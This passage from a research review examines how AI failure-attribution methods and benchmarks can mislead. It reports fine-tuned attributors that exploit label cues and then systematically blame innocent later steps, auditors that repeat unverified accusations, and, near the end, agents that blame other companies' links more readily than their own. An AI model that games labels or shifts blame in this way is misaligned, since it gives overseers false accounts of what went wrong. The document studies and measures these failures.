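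AgenTracer-8B keeps a large advantage on the short, algorithm-assembled traces. On the hand-built half, it found the correct step in only five more of the 58 runs than a baseline that always names the last step, and that difference could be chance. A baseline that always names the first step does much worse there.

Three rules are also a weak baseline. On the algorithm-assembled half, always blaming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly more often than the best method that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested in 2025. The specialised attributors in the table are still much more accurate than this rule.

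Naagarajan and Streif ran several attributors themselves, and none had a lift on agent traces that survived a correction for multiple testing. The lift did survive for six other combinations of model and test set, so a skilled attributor can pass the correction. In all six, a general model was looking for the first wrong step in a written maths solution, where position predicts very little.

### A faulty step that gives itself away

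In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) hid much more of the trace. They started with Who&When Pro, the benchmark with inserted faults. Two of its eight text-based systems, ALFAgent and smolagents, record the agent's reasoning at each step. ALFAgent plays a text game about moving household objects.

Their classifier scores each step separately, using counts of the words and word pairs in it, and picks the step with the highest score as the faulty one. It therefore cannot detect contradictions between steps. Given only the reasoning text, it found the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 smolagents runs. GPT-4.1, given the whole trace of each ALFAgent run, found the faulty step in 58.8% of them. Without the reasoning text, the classifier's accuracy fell to 21.2% on ALFAgent and 72.1% on smolagents.

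There are two possible explanations for this. A careful reader may be able to spot the mistake from the faulty step alone. In one ALFAgent run, for example, the agent wrote that a CD would do in place of a cellphone. Alternatively, the method of inserting faults may leave a recognisable style. In another run, the agent wrote that it had accounted for a book, and only an earlier step shows that it had not found the book. The classifier caught both mistakes. Xu and Gao's tests do not distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

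Some marks of the insertion are easy to see, however. In smolagents, none of the 3,276 faulty steps had a formatted block of Python code in its reasoning, while 3,593 of the 8,013 steps before them did. The classifier didn't depend on this difference, since its accuracy rose slightly when the researchers removed the code. In 310 of 311 ALFAgent runs, the recorded reasoning stops at the faulty step, because the system resumed after the insertion without recording any more. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these labels came to depend on that stopping point.

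The labels also favour different positions in different systems. Always blaming the final step is correct in 78.8% of the benchmark's runs from MathChat, a system for maths problems. In ALFAgent, always blaming the final or second-to-last step, whichever works better, is correct in only 0.6% of runs. Making that same choice for each system finds 51.4% of the faults in all 6,257 text runs. An attributor could therefore learn to recognise the system and blame the position where its faults are usually labelled.

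These cues point to steps, and they don't necessarily lead to blaming one agent for another's mistake. GPT-4.1 named the right agent in every ALFAgent run, even though it often got the step wrong.

### Injected and natural failures

AFTraj, the dataset Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built for AgentForesight, mixes injected faults with mistakes agents made on their own. Its test scores the turn an attributor names in its first alarm. Xu and Gao trained another word classifier that uses only the current turn. It was right on 82 of 163 failures, the same number as GPT-4.1, which was given every turn so far.

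The classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of the 163 faults in the test set, but only 36 of these were the same. The classifier found 65.7% of the 108 injected faults and 20.0% of the 55 natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Their totals are equal only because the test set has about twice as many injected faults as natural ones. In an even mix, GPT-4.1 would lead by about eight points.

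Every coding failure in this test was injected, so the gap could be partly due to the subject matter. Xu and Gao therefore ran a second experiment on 468 failures from AFTraj's agentic tasks alone, training separate classifiers on the injected and the natural failures. One used the words of each turn, and the other used only the turn's structure, meaning who took it, where it came in the run, how long it was and whether it contained two formatting markers.

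The words were more useful than structure on injected failures (64.2% compared with 44.6%), but structure did at least as well as the words on natural failures (63.1% compared with 58.1%).

The 63.1% figure is the most relevant one here because nobody chose where to put these faults, and a classifier that couldn't read what the agents said still found most of the labelled turns. Always naming the same turn number found only 34.4%. Some of the difference may well come from knowing which agent was acting, which would be expected if the labels were biased towards certain components. But the classifier used position and length as well as the agent's role, and some roles may make more mistakes. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to test role by itself and confirm the labels by replay.

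### Blaming every agent

*Aegis* instead requires an attributor to name every faulty agent in a conversation. This format allows the crudest form of blame, which is to accuse every agent. Xu and Gao compared that strategy with GPT-4.1 on 600 conversations.

A common score for such tasks is micro-F1, which pools the accusations from all conversations and balances the share of accusations that are correct against the share of guilty agents that are accused. Accusing every agent does badly on the first measure but well on the second. It scored 49.2% overall, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1.

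GPT-4.1 did much better than the rule when the attributor had to name exactly the right set of agents, scoring 20.7% to the rule's 1.5%. Inconsistent spellings of agents' names explain part of the tie on micro-F1, but even after Xu and Gao corrected capitalization and stray spaces, GPT-4.1 led by only 4.3 points. Developers waste work on every agent that is wrongly blamed, yet a training reward based on micro-F1 would be nearly the same for GPT-4.1's answers as for blaming the entire team.

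### How conventions choose the culprit

The give-up point is one convention that decides where blame goes, and TraceElephant uses another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected its 220 failures from three agent systems and told labellers to consider whose job it was to catch a mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to spot it two steps later, labellers blame the verifier, because the run was recoverable until then.

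Under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, the agent that invented the fact is to blame, because correcting that earlier action would have saved the run. Both conventions are reasonable, since a company that wants better checking may prefer to blame the verifier, and one that wants fewer invented facts may prefer to blame the agent that invented them. But an attributor trained on TraceElephant's labels would learn to blame verifiers in cases where one trained on Who&When would blame the agents they were supposed to check.

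Labellers can also lack the information they need. Who&When records what agents wrote but not the full instructions and context they received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the dataset's 184 failures, a developer couldn't reliably assign blame from the outputs alone. Labels for those failures have to rest partly on assumption, and a model trained on them could learn any assumptions the labellers made about which agent is usually unreliable.

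The choice of which faults to inject also skews the labels. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentChaosBench, a benchmark that injects ten types of fault equally often into five applications. Five of those types affect a tool, three affect the communication between agents, one affects a language-model call and one affects a guardrail, the check that should block forbidden requests. Tools are therefore at fault in half of the 250 faulty traces, regardless of how often they fail in practice.

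The researchers also required the faults to be visible. An automatic audit compared each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same task, and if the expected sign was missing, they repaired the injection until it appeared. This makes the labels trustworthy, but it excludes faults that do damage without leaving the expected sign, so an attributor trained on data like this would have no examples of them. The remaining faults are still difficult to attribute. The language models the researchers tested named the right component in at most 31% of cases, and they almost never recognised a bypassed guardrail from a single trace.

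### Several errors, one label

Many failed runs contain more than one mistake. In TRAIL, a set of 143 agent traces with human annotations, Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one marked error in 81.1% of traces and an average of about four per trace. Choosing one of those errors as the label requires a rule. The usual rule is to take the earliest error, which puts more of the blame on planners and other agents that act early.

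People also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs for MP-Bench. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%.

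Labellers agreed more on TraceElephant than on MP-Bench. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before the labellers discussed unclear cases, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. One likely reason for the higher agreement is that TraceElephant's labellers had to pick one decisive step under a shared definition, while MP-Bench's experts could mark as many steps as they liked and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance about which strategy was correct.

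In and colleagues argue that many failures have several valid culprits. In their example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first and blamed the step that turned to code instead. Another accepted starting with code and blamed a different step. Both had a defensible idea of a good run. If a benchmark allows only one label, one expert's answer counts as wrong, and so does the answer of any attributor that agrees with that expert.

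In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and score attributors against that ranking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the runs from a hand-built system, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. They conclude that language models looked weak at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks allowed only one answer. That seems too generous, because their score gives credit for partial matches and so measures an easier task than finding the correction that would have saved the run. The ranking also doesn't correct for a bias that all three experts share, so if they all blame the agent that crashed, that agent goes to the top of the list.

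An attributor could learn to scapegoat a component if the experts' mistakes tend to blame that component. Random disagreement between experts gives it no such pattern to learn. Neither alpha nor the counts of shared marks show which components the experts' mistakes tend to blame.

### The loudest component

The two audits measured bias towards positions and wording. Neither they nor the studies of annotator agreement measured whether people blame a conspicuous component when a less noticeable one caused the failure. Testing this would require labellers to judge the same replay-confirmed failure with and without a conspicuous component that did not cause it.

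The nearest measurement comes from cloud software, where an application consists of many small services and each reports figures such as response time and processor load. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) tested 16 ways of finding the faulty service or component, including three simple rules they added for comparison. One of these rules ranks components by how much their figures changed after the failure began, so it effectively blames the most conspicuous one. On one of three applications in the RCAEval benchmark, it was more accurate than all five published methods that they ran.

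In RCAEval, blaming the service that changed most was often correct. The labels come from injected faults, so they don't reflect engineers' prejudices. Training on such cases would reward a model for following this rule. The model would then blame the wrong service if a configuration error caused little change in its own service but many alarms in another.

Hu and colleagues also found an accidental constant accuser. An update to a software library broke a published method called CausalRCA, but the method kept producing answers and gave no error message. In all 30 test cases, it ranked the candidates in the order of the columns in its input table.

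Scoring can also favour the visible symptom. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can explain real cloud incidents, and some of its scores count the words that a model's explanation shares with the official one. In one example, file uploads had failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model mentioned the uploads but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database". It still scored highly, because official explanations often have the form "A due to B" and the model had described A well. If developers used such a score as a training reward, they would reward the model for describing the symptom accurately, even when it blamed the wrong component.

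Models sometimes blame the component that reports a problem. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models diagnosing cloud faults, has a category for this mistake. In its example, a web service logs that an error occurred in a service further down the chain, and the model names the web service as the root cause.

Results from agent traces are mixed. In Magentic-One, one of three systems in TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues found that attribution was correct for 8% of errors in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. They suggest that early planning mistakes stay hidden while late ones produce visible contradictions. That fits an attributor that favours conspicuous evidence, but they didn't vary how visible the errors were. Accuracy in the other two systems also hardly depended on position.

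Other results point the other way. On *Aegis*, Xu and Gao tried blaming only the agent that spoke most often, one simple measure of conspicuousness. This matched the labelled set of agents exactly in 6.2% of conversations, so the labels there do not generally single out the most talkative agent. In 53 of the ALFAgent runs, the reasoning at the faulty step explicitly mentions repetition, usually starting with "Repetitive loop". GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 15% of those runs, compared with 68% of the others.

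## What trained attributors do when the cue is moved

Predictable labels let an attributor learn a shortcut, but they don't prove that it learns one. A better test is to change the cue, leave the fault where it is, and see whether the verdict changes. Xu and Gao ran this test on the 311 ALFAgent runs in Who&When Pro, and their experiment is the most direct evidence on what training with blame labels teaches a model.

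### A side effect of inserting the fault

Each ALFAgent run has 30 steps. An instruction added to the agent's prompt at one step introduces the fault, and in all but one of the runs the recorded reasoning stops at that step.

An attributor can therefore find almost every fault by naming the last step that has any reasoning, without reading the text. None of the benchmark's seven other text-based systems has this flaw.

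Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on traces that were each labeled with the number of the faulty step. The models learned to output that number without writing any reasoning first. The researchers trained each model twice with different random seeds and always tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

Before training, the smaller model found the faulty step in 5.5% of runs and the larger one in 51.4%. After training, all four versions found it in at least 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%), about 41 percentage points more than GPT-4.1 without that training. The test tasks were new, so memorised answers can't explain these scores.

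### Filling in the missing reasoning

To move the cue, Xu and Gao filled all 6,540 empty reasoning fields after the fault. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one sentence for each, giving a purpose for the action at that step. They didn't tell the model which step was faulty, and an automatic check confirmed that no sentence contained words such as "error" or "wrong". They also reviewed 72 of the sentences by hand and found a minor problem in one.

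The original reasoning, actions and observations stayed the same. The agent still made the same mistake at the same step, but its reasoning continued to step 30.

The edited traces are in one way more typical than the originals, because agents that record their reasoning usually keep recording it after a mistake. In smolagents, the reasoning continues to the final step in all but nine of 3,276 runs. An attributor that works only when the reasoning stops at the fault would be of little use on such traces.

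The table shows how often each attributor found the faulty step. In a milder version of the test, the researchers filled each empty field with the same generic sentence rather than with reasoning about the task.

| Attributor | Original (%) | Generic sentence added (%) | Task reasoning added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 5.5 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained, first seed | 100.0 | 70.4 | 2.3 |
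| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained, second seed | 99.7 | 40.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.4 | 50.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, first seed | 99.7 | 86.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, second seed | 99.7 | 98.4 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 48.2 |
| o3 | 56.3 | 60.8 | not run |

With the task reasoning added, the trained versions of the smaller model lost 98 and 99 points, which left them less accurate than a random guess among 30 steps (3.3%). The trained versions of the larger model lost 36 and 31 points. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.

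### Dependence without following

The obvious explanation is that the trained models had learned to name the last step with reasoning. If so, they should now name step 30. Xu and Gao test this with a measure they call the follow rate. Write $f(X)$ for the step an attributor names in trace $X$, $c(X)$ for the step the cue points to, and $X'$ for the edited trace. The follow rate is

$$\mathcal{F}=\Pr\left[f(X')=c(X')\,\middle|\,f(X)=c(X),\ c(X')\neq c(X)\right].$$

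The score is the fraction of runs in which the answer moved to the cue's new place. It includes only runs in which the attributor originally named the cued step and the edit moved the cue. An attributor that simply follows the cue scores close to 1.

The trained models' follow rates were close to 0. The highest was 8.4% (26 of 310 answers), for one version of the smaller model. The other version of that model never named step 30, and each version of the larger model switched to it in 7 of 309 runs. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 together had 361 correct answers, none of which changed to step 30.

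The trained models' accuracy collapsed when the cue was moved, although the follow rate alone would suggest that they ignored it. Every answer that went from right to wrong blamed a step after the fault. The smaller model's two versions lost 304 and 309 correct answers, of which 216 and 175 changed to step 29. For the larger model, the median step blamed in such answers was 25. The fault comes at about step 9 on average, so many of these answers were far off.

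A preference for the positions that the labels favour also can't explain why the models blamed step 29. It was the faulty step in only two of the 311 runs, so training had almost never rewarded them for naming it.

When the researchers added the generic sentence, 41 answers from one version of the larger model and 4 from the other moved from the faulty step to the one immediately after it. That is the first step with the added sentence, which suggests the models had learned to locate the end of the original reasoning and were now missing it by one step. More realistic reasoning hides that transition better, which may be why answers drifted towards the end of the run when it was used. The follow rate doesn't capture this dependence because it only counts answers that land on the cue's new position.

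### Whether something else caused the collapse

Any confusion caused by the added text itself explains only a small part of what the trained models lost. Untrained Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points on the same edited traces. The classifier that scores each step on its own words, and so can't use the place where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points.

The researchers also placed the generic sentence on every step before the fault, which leaves the cue intact, and neither of the two trained models they tested lost any points. When they placed the same sentence after the fault, those models lost 59.2 and 1.3 points, so its position mattered more than its content. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 2.6 points with the sentence after the fault, more than the second trained model did, so this test alone would not reliably identify which attributors depend on the cue.

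The models may instead have learned how an inserted fault is worded. Xu and Gao had DeepSeek reword the reasoning at the faulty step in the 285 runs where the fault was not at step 1. Neither trained model lost accuracy. Wording could still be a second cue, however, because the reasoning in these runs still stopped at the fault, and the rewording only weakened the wording signal. The step-by-step classifier still found 273 of the 285 faults.

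The added sentences don't seem to have resembled faulty ones, because the words that most strongly led the classifier to suspect a step were rarer in the added sentences than in the faulty steps' reasoning. "Keeps", for instance, appears in 22.3% of the faulty steps' reasoning and in none of the added sentences.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost some correct answers but also gained some. GPT-4.1 got 28 runs wrong that it had previously got right, and 15 right that it had previously got wrong. The four trained models each lost between 96 and 309 correct answers and gained a total of one.

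Untrained judges resisted this cue, but they don't resist all cues. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested four judges on five datasets and found that a cue favouring a particular verdict could sway them, even when they could investigate the run themselves. The leading commercial models changed their verdicts more often the harder they investigated.

### How much of this is scapegoating

Whether these models were scapegoating depends on whether training caused the false blame, whether the accused steps were innocent, and whether the trace still contained enough evidence to find the fault.

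There is strong evidence that training caused the collapse. The untrained and trained versions of Qwen3-8B received the same prompt and the same edited traces, and only the trained versions collapsed. The effect also appeared with both seeds and both model sizes.

The evidence that the blamed steps were not at fault is good but less certain. Xu and Gao scored answers against the benchmark's labels and did not replay the runs. A later step might also contain a mistake, particularly after the agent has gone off course. But the inserted fault comes earlier, and adding a sentence that explains the purpose of an action is unlikely to move the decisive error to step 29.

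The evidence was still usable for the larger model, since its untrained version found the fault in 46.9% of the edited runs. The untrained smaller model hardly ever found it, so training had given that model a shortcut instead of the ability it lacked. When the shortcut stopped working, its answers were nearly always wrong and nearly always too late in the run.

Training thus taught both models to systematically blame the wrong steps, and their benchmark scores hid this. This meets the definition of scapegoating, but in a narrower sense than the word might suggest. The trained models gave only a step number, so the experiment couldn't show whether they preferred to blame one agent over another. If a system's verifier always acted last, a model that habitually blamed late steps would blame the verifier most, but the experiment didn't test this. There is also no sign of a motive. Xu and Gao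 didn't ask the models which step they would rerun, or give them anything to gain from a false accusation.

The table also shows that training on the labels helped the larger model, even without the cue. On the edited traces, the trained versions of Qwen3-8B scored 64.0% and 68.8%, well above the untrained version and GPT-4.1. The model might still have learned the wording of inserted faults, since the classifier found 91.0% of the faults in these traces from the words of single steps.

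Training could also bring out an ability that the model already had. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* supports this idea with experiments on models whose weights the researchers never changed. A simple classifier reading the activations of Qwen2.5-7B found the faulty step in 47.6% of test runs from the algorithm-assembled half of Who&When. With the best prompt, the model itself found it in 14.3%. The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the model whose attention tended to settle on the faulty step and the parts that produced its answer, and the model's accuracy rose to 30.2%. They used labelled runs to train the classifier and choose those parts, so a cue in the labels could have influenced both results.

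### What reinforcement learning might change

Xu and Gao trained their models to copy the labels. They did not test an attributor like AgenTracer-8B, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on a mix of replayed and injected failures. That training could make an attributor either more or less reliant on the cue.

An attributor that writes out its reasoning before answering has more chance to compare steps, and training on data from several systems makes a flaw in any one of them less useful as a shortcut. But a reward like AgenTracer's reinforces a shortcut as readily as a correct diagnosis. Running the same edited traces through an attributor trained this way would help show whether it relies on shortcuts.

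It is also unclear how often ordinary training data contains a cue this strong. Real faults can differ greatly from injected ones. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark of faults in data-processing systems, compares 258 runs with injected faults with 60 runs based on ten real incidents. The two sets shared no broad fault types, and almost all the real faults were logic errors that gave no visible sign of trouble. Three models nevertheless ranked in the same order on both sets. A ranking can therefore stay the same on real faults even when the cues that accompany injected faults are absent, but three models are too few to show that it usually does.

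### Results on other benchmarks

Some attributors lose their advantage on other benchmarks, as they should if they had learned only the quirks of their training data. Jin and colleagues compared their attributor, ReCast, with ASCon and with *StepFinder* (2026), which trains a small model on failures and labels that a language model generated. The table shows step accuracy. ReCast was trained on other runs from the same benchmark for the top two rows, and on a separate collection of 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs for the rest. The comparison column gives the best of three general models that judged each trace step by step without training on the task.

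| Benchmark | Best untrained judge (%) | StepFinder (%) | ASCon (%) | ReCast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTraj | 54.4 | 73.8 | 83.0 | 84.1 |
| Who&When Pro | 63.6 | 69.8 | 82.7 | 91.4 |
| Who&When, algorithm-assembled | 32.3 | 22.9 | 26.3 | 45.4 |
| Who&When, hand-built | 21.3 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 33.3 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 29.4 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 18.9 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 27.0 |

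StepFinder led the untrained judges on both familiar benchmarks but fell behind them on three of the four other test sets. ASCon kept a clear lead on only one of the four. ReCast led on all four, so some of what it learned was useful there too, but its lead was 6 to 13 points, down from 28 to 30 on the familiar benchmarks. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the lost advantage had come from cues, because the familiar benchmarks contain many injected faults and the others contain natural ones, which are harder to locate.

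Other researchers found similar limits. Jiang and colleagues tested ASCon on Who&When without further training. It beat StepFinder but not all of the methods based on general language models. In tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, StepFinder's step accuracy ranged from 6.7% to 30.0% across five sets of traces. Their own method, which was not trained on step labels, beat it on all five.

The best evidence that learned skill can transfer comes from reinforcement learning. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,400 failures from several sources, including AgenTracer's dataset and AFTraj. They tried GRPO and a related method, GSPO, and kept four test sets entirely out of training.

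| Test set | Untrained: step (%) | GRPO: step (%) | GSPO: step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built | 15.5 | 17.2 | 20.7 |
| Who&When, algorithm-assembled | 31.8 | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Who&When Pro | 49.7 | 63.9 | 63.4 |
| TraceElephant | 4.1 | 35.2 | 38.4 |

Training helped on every test set, which would be hard to explain if the model had learned only a flaw in one source of data. The gain was small on the hand-built runs, where GRPO added one correct step out of 58 and GSPO added three. On TraceElephant, both trained versions beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found 32.0% of the faulty steps.

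Some of the TraceElephant gain may have come from learning how to report a step number. When Su and colleagues left the model untrained but automatically improved its prompts and tools, it named the right agent about half the time and the right step less than 10% of the time. That would make sense if the model often understood roughly what had happened but had trouble identifying the exact step in the required form.

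None of these transfer studies moved a cue while leaving the fault in place. Changing the benchmark also changes the agents, tasks, faults and format, so a skilled attributor can do badly because the format is unfamiliar. An attributor can also do well by using a cue that both benchmarks share, such as the style in which language models write inserted mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif removed one shared cue, position, and several published attributors kept an advantage on some test sets, but those attributors could still use wording and agents' roles.

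### Training on claims that may be false

The training task also affects what an attributor carries over to new cases. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on data from *Aegis*. In the direct version, the model read a trace and named the faulty agents and their types of error. In the other, it received one claim at a time, for example that some agent had ignored the conversation history, and decided whether the trace supported the claim, contradicted it or left it unsettled. It named an agent only if it judged the claim supported.

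Direct training worked well on familiar data but sometimes badly on other data. The model's micro-F1 for naming agents rose from 27.6% to 60.0% on *Aegis* and from 40.9% to 43.5% on Who&When, but fell from 24.3% to 8.3% on TRAIL. The version trained to check claims improved slightly on TRAIL, from 30.3% to 31.8%.

The fall on TRAIL isn't clear evidence of misplaced blame. Changing only the prompting method raised GPT-4o-mini's agent score on the same traces from 3.3% to 87.4%, so the score depends heavily on how the attributor is prompted for the agent's name. Direct training also raised the agent score of a different model, Qwen3-8B, from 27.8% to 45.5% on Who&When.

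Qiao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by holding back four of the 14 error types in *Aegis* from training, then giving both versions a description of them at test time. Direct training cut the score for recognising these errors from 30.6% to 12.9%, while training on claims raised it from 37.0% to 40.1%. Many of the claims used in training are false or unproven, and the correct answer to these names no agent. They give the model practice in withholding blame, which it doesn't get when every training example has a culprit.

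## How attributors repeat accusations already in the record

A trace can contain accusations as well as clues, and an attributor can repeat an accusation without checking it. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured how often this happens when the attributor works from the agents' own reports.

The study began with a different question, and its preregistered hypothesis failed. Arslan expected that agents with shared responsibility would raise alarms less reliably than agents with individual responsibility, and that the gap would widen as more companies shared the work. The gap did not widen for either of the two models that played the agents. The main results on repeated accusations come from exploratory analyses, so they deserve more caution than a preregistered finding. However, Arslan fixed the protocols for two later replications before collecting their data.

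### A supply chain with six links

Six agents each handle one step of a simulated supply chain: certifying raw materials, manufacturing, inspecting quality, moving freight, receiving goods at a distribution centre, and receiving them at a shop. Each agent files a report after finishing its step. If the agent raises an alarm, its report gives the type of problem, the suspected step and a written explanation.

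Arslan planted one defect in every faulty run, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing required record. Each of the first five links had the defect equally often, so always accusing the same one of these would be right exactly 20% of the time. The sixth link never had a defect, because no later agent could have noticed it. Every faulty run also had a matching run without the defect.

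The agents never saw each other's reports. A separate model, Qwen3-30B, acted as the auditor and had to name the link where the defect entered. It read either the initial paperwork and the agents' reports, or the raw documentation of the same run.

Accuracy alone can't separate a poor investigator from a constant accuser, so Arslan also measured the mutual information between the true link $X$ and the accused link $Y$:

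$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

When five links are equally likely to be at fault, accusations that are always right carry $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits of information about which link it was, and accusations that always name the same link carry 0. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini's agents accused link 1 in 95% of their attributions, and their attributions carried only 0.046 bits. Claude Haiku 4.5's carried 0.715 bits. The agents could have left the suspected step blank, but they did so in at most 0.3% of alarms.

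### Reports and raw documents

The table shows how often the auditor found the true link.

| Agents' model | Auditor read | All faulty runs (%) | An agent suspected the true link (%) | No agent suspected it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reports | 26.0 | 70.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Documents | 63.9 | 76.7 | 60.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reports | 63.2 | 80.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Documents | 63.3 | 69.1 | 69.4 |

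When none of GPT-4.1 Mini's agents had suspected the true link (last column), the auditor found it in 4.1% of runs when it read their reports and in 60.3% when it read the documents. Guessing randomly among the five links would have been right 20% of the time. Always blaming link 5 would have been right 31.0% of the time, because the agents accused link 1 so often that few runs with a fault there ended up in this group.

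The auditor did so much worse than chance because 94.4% of the origins it named in these runs were ones that an agent had proposed, and all of those were wrong.

Repeating an accusation can also be correct. When one of Claude Haiku 4.5's agents had suspected the right link, the auditor did better with the reports than with the documents. Haiku's agents missed the true link in about 27% of the runs that Arslan sorted this way, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini's.

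### Deleting one clause

Reports differ from raw documents in many ways, so comparing the two can't show what misled the auditor. Arslan therefore edited the reports to remove only the clause stating the suspected origin, leaving the alarm, the type of problem and the agent's explanation.

| Agents' model | Agents' suggestions | With the clause (%) | Without it (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
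| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1 | 45.2 | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5 | 55.7 | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7 | 35.4 | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6 | 71.6 | −9.0 |

In the first row, the share of the auditor's answers that matched an agent's suspect fell from 94.4% to 3.4%. The observations had not changed, so the clause must have caused much of the damage. Other causes contributed too, since the auditor still did better with the raw documents (60.3%) than with the shortened reports (45.2%).

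Arslan ruled out several other explanations. In the first comparison, the two versions ran two days apart, so the model could have changed in between, but running both together in random order gave similar gains of 41.3 and 29.0 points. The auditor also abstained less often without the clause, so its gains did not come from avoiding hard cases.

Some of the agents' written explanations might still have revealed the true link. Excluding those runs did not change the gain with GPT-4.1 Mini's reports, but it reduced the gain with Claude Haiku 4.5's reports to 20.1 points.

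The clause did the most harm when the fault was far from link 1. The auditor found only 0.8% of the faults at link 5 when it saw GPT-4.1 Mini's wrong suggestions, compared with 73.5% when it didn't. Removing the suggestions raised accuracy on faults at link 2 only from 1.3% to 8.8%, so removing an accusation doesn't make an auditor good at finding early mistakes.

Whether to delete the clause depends on how often the agents are wrong. If their suggestions miss the true link in a share $p$ of runs, the expected change in the auditor's accuracy with GPT-4.1 Mini's reports is

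$$\Delta=41.2\,p-14.7\,(1-p),$$

which is positive when $p$ is above about 26%. For Claude Haiku 4.5's reports, the break-even point is about 25%, very close to the 27% of runs in which its agents were actually wrong. That explains why deleting the clause barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy there, from 63.2% to 63.5%.

For GPT-4.1 Mini's reports, overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5%. This is lower than the accuracy in either group in the table, so the total must include runs outside those two groups.

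Developers can estimate $p$ from test runs in which they know the culprit, if real faults resemble the test cases. Arslan suggests storing observations and conclusions in separate fields, so a developer can keep the conclusions but withhold them from the auditor.

### False alarms in clean runs

Arslan then used the clean runs to test whether the auditor would name a culprit when there was none. The prompt said that there might be no defect and that reporting none was acceptable.

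In 7,996 clean runs where every agent stayed silent, the auditor never alleged a defect. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. The second figure comes from only 281 runs, because the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents rarely raised false alarms.

So the auditor rejected some false alarms but never raised its own in a quiet run. Staying silent was correct in those runs, but it would be a weakness if the agents had missed a real fault, which seems to happen often. According to *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing multi-agent systems, a verifier or orchestrator that was not the labelled culprit stayed silent through the decisive error in 58.7% of Who&When traces. An attributor that mostly relays alarms would get no help from those agents.

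An accusation can also come from the auditor's own prompt. When developers ask an attributor which agent caused a failure, they imply that one of the agents did. In an earlier version of the clean-run test, Arslan reused a prompt stating that someone had introduced a defect. The auditor accepted this in 62.3% and 83.3% of the silent clean runs for the two agent models. Arslan discarded that test because it measured obedience to a false premise. The neutral wording also raised accuracy on faulty runs with GPT-4.1 Mini's reports, from 26.0% to 38.2%.

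A model can do more than relay accusations if it has evidence to check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the work of a simulated support desk and asked a 14-billion-parameter model to find them. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. Shown only the customer's request and that reply, the model flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, and flagged their clean versions equally often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of those faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. A scripted support desk is much simpler than most real systems, but the result shows that language models can avoid the relaying seen in Arslan's study.

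### Why the agents blamed the first link

The original accusations came from the agents, and Arslan tested two explanations for them.

One possible explanation was self-protection, which the evidence at first seemed to support strongly. When each link belonged to a different company, GPT-4.1 Mini's agents named the right link in 37.2% of cases where the defect began at another company, but in only 6.1% where it began at their own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

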